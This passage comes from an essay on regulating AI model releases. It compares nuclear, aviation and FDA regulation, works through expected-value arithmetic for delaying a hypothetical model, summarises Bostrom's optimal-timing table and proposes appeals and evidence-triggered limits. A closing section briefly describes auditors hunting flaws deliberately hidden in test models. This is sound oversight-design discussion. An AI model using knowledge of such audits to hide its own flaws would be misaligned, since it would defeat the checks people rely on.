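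The argument over costs has the same difficulty. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* reports that safety rules explained some of the excess, and that later plants of an existing design cost more than the first. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* names regulation as the main cause. Both explanations could be partly right, because a rule that changes during construction leaves workers waiting, and the cost is then counted as labour. The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly* also cites cheap natural gas, expensive finance and the lack of a permanent waste site.

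Congress passed a law in 2024 to make nuclear licensing more efficient, and President Trump issued executive orders on licensing in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). But the evidence that licensing held reactors back is weaker than the evidence on drugs, where researchers could compare drug reviews before and after 1992.

Commercial aviation grew under strict safety rules, from about 310 million passengers in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. Governments certify each airliner's design and license its pilots, and investigators publish the causes of serious crashes. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Safety probably helped this growth, since people who fear a crash are less likely to fly. Better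 jets and cheaper fares also helped. When Congress ended government control of American routes and fares in 1978, it kept the safety rules.

Nick Reese, a former American homeland security official quoted by ABC News, suggested judging success in AI the way we judge it for airlines, by whether planes run on time and don't crash. But regulators learned many of aviation's rules from crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people and left wreckage to examine. An AI board would have to write some of its rules before the first disaster, so it would be more likely than aviation regulators to forbid the wrong things.

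### When waiting is worth it

If a mistake would be permanent, it can be worth giving something up to wait for more information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing wilderness, which people can do later but can't easily undo.

Suppose Dogwood's model is worth 100 to the world if it is safe and does 1,000 of harm if it is dangerous, which has a 5 per cent chance. Releasing it now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 on average. A six-month test would reduce the benefit to 90, and would flag 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Waiting for the test is worth

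0.95 × 0.9 × 90 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 ≈ 67,

so the board should wait. If Dogwood could withdraw a dangerous model after it had done only 50 of harm, releasing it now would be worth 92.5 and waiting only about 76. A board could therefore be more relaxed about a model that runs only on its developer's computers than about one whose weights anyone can download.

Waiting also makes sense only if the board learns something from it. If the test could not distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, waiting would be worth 35.5, less than releasing the model now. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

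Amodei still opposes stopping AI development. In November he called it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he compared safety measures to insurance that might reduce economic growth from 10 per cent a year to 9. At the lower rate, the economy would take about ten years to reach the size it would otherwise reach in nine.

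### The cost of delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. It considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. It assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence had a probability x of killing everyone, it would still raise average remaining life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x was below about 97 per cent.

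That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then let safety research reduce the risk over time, and the best delay became

t = ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]/r,

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

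| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

These answers depend heavily on the assumptions. If people value next year's benefits 3 per cent less than this year's, the best delay for a 50 per cent risk that falls 1 per cent a year rises from zero to 29 years. The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes an average of 40 years left at a constant death rate, which means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. With the actual rate, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls 10 per cent a year grows from eight months to about eleven years. The eleven-year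 figure is somewhat too high, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

Bostrom left future generations out of the calculation, and anyone who counts them would accept much longer delays for a small reduction in extinction risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

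He tentatively advised moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, when researchers can study the actual system. Amodei also wants to spend the extra time studying real systems, but he thinks today's models are already close enough to the dangerous ones for that to be useful. The two disagree mainly about when the time is best spent.

Bostrom also warned that a brief pause could become a permanent ban, because the people in charge could postpone the launch each time the date arrived. He thought competition would usually prevent this, but that the risk was greater if an international body had broad discretion over timing.

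### Making needless refusals rarer

A deadline keeps reviewers from postponing a decision forever, but the drug studies suggest that rushed reviewers make worse decisions. Its effect also depends on what happens when the reviewers miss it. If the model were then approved automatically, Dogwood could send them more paperwork than they could read and wait for the deadline to pass. The deadline would achieve little if missing it counted as a refusal. Instead, the board could be required to publish its reasons for the delay and a new date.

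Deadlines also work poorly without enough staff. In the third quarter of 2025 the FDA missed 11 per cent of its deadlines, up from the usual 4 per cent. *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025) cites analysts who linked this to strain inside the agency. Carpenter's team, quoted in Psychiatric Times, recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines. Cohen and colleagues suggested that some drugs approved in busy periods get a second review before final permission.

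The board could also publish an estimate of the benefits lost through each refusal, next to the harm it expects the refusal to prevent. That would help people who don't know they are losing anything. Much of the information would have to come from Dogwood, which has a reason to exaggerate, so the board should later compare its estimates with what similar models achieved elsewhere. Some companies may prefer secrecy, though. The FDA recently paused publication of its rejection letters after an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, according to PharmaVoice (2026).

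An appeal to a second panel would correct many mistakes. Suppose one vote on the first panel is enough to block a model, while a second, independent panel needs three votes to block it. If developers appeal every refusal, only about 1.3 per cent of safe models stay blocked, and about 0.5 per cent of dangerous ones get through. But if Dogwood could keep submitting a dangerous model to new panels, it would have a 4.6 per cent chance of winning approval within ten attempts. Limiting developers to one appeal unless they have new evidence would avoid this. The second panel also needs protection from pressure. In 2016 a senior FDA official overruled the agency's reviewers to approve a muscular dystrophy drug, partly out of concern for the manufacturer's finances.

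The most promising remedy is a limit that loosens when specified evidence arrives. Bostrom's simulations favoured this approach over a fixed launch date because the decision-maker could launch sooner if tests went well and wait longer if they didn't. Alder, Birch and Cedar could agree to double their limit once auditors find all 60 flaws that a separate team has hidden in test models. Auditors who miss 5 per cent of such flaws on average would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all 60. Because the parties would set this condition in advance, none could block the increase later by withholding its vote.

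The FDA already does something similar when it approves a drug on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. More than one in ten new drugs since 1992 took this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease this way because the drug cleared plaques from the brain, although its advisers doubted that patients would benefit. Planted flaws may be a similarly poor test of the auditors, since they could be easier to find than flaws that arise in training. The limit should therefore rise in small steps, and stop rising if a real incident reveals a flaw that the auditors missed.
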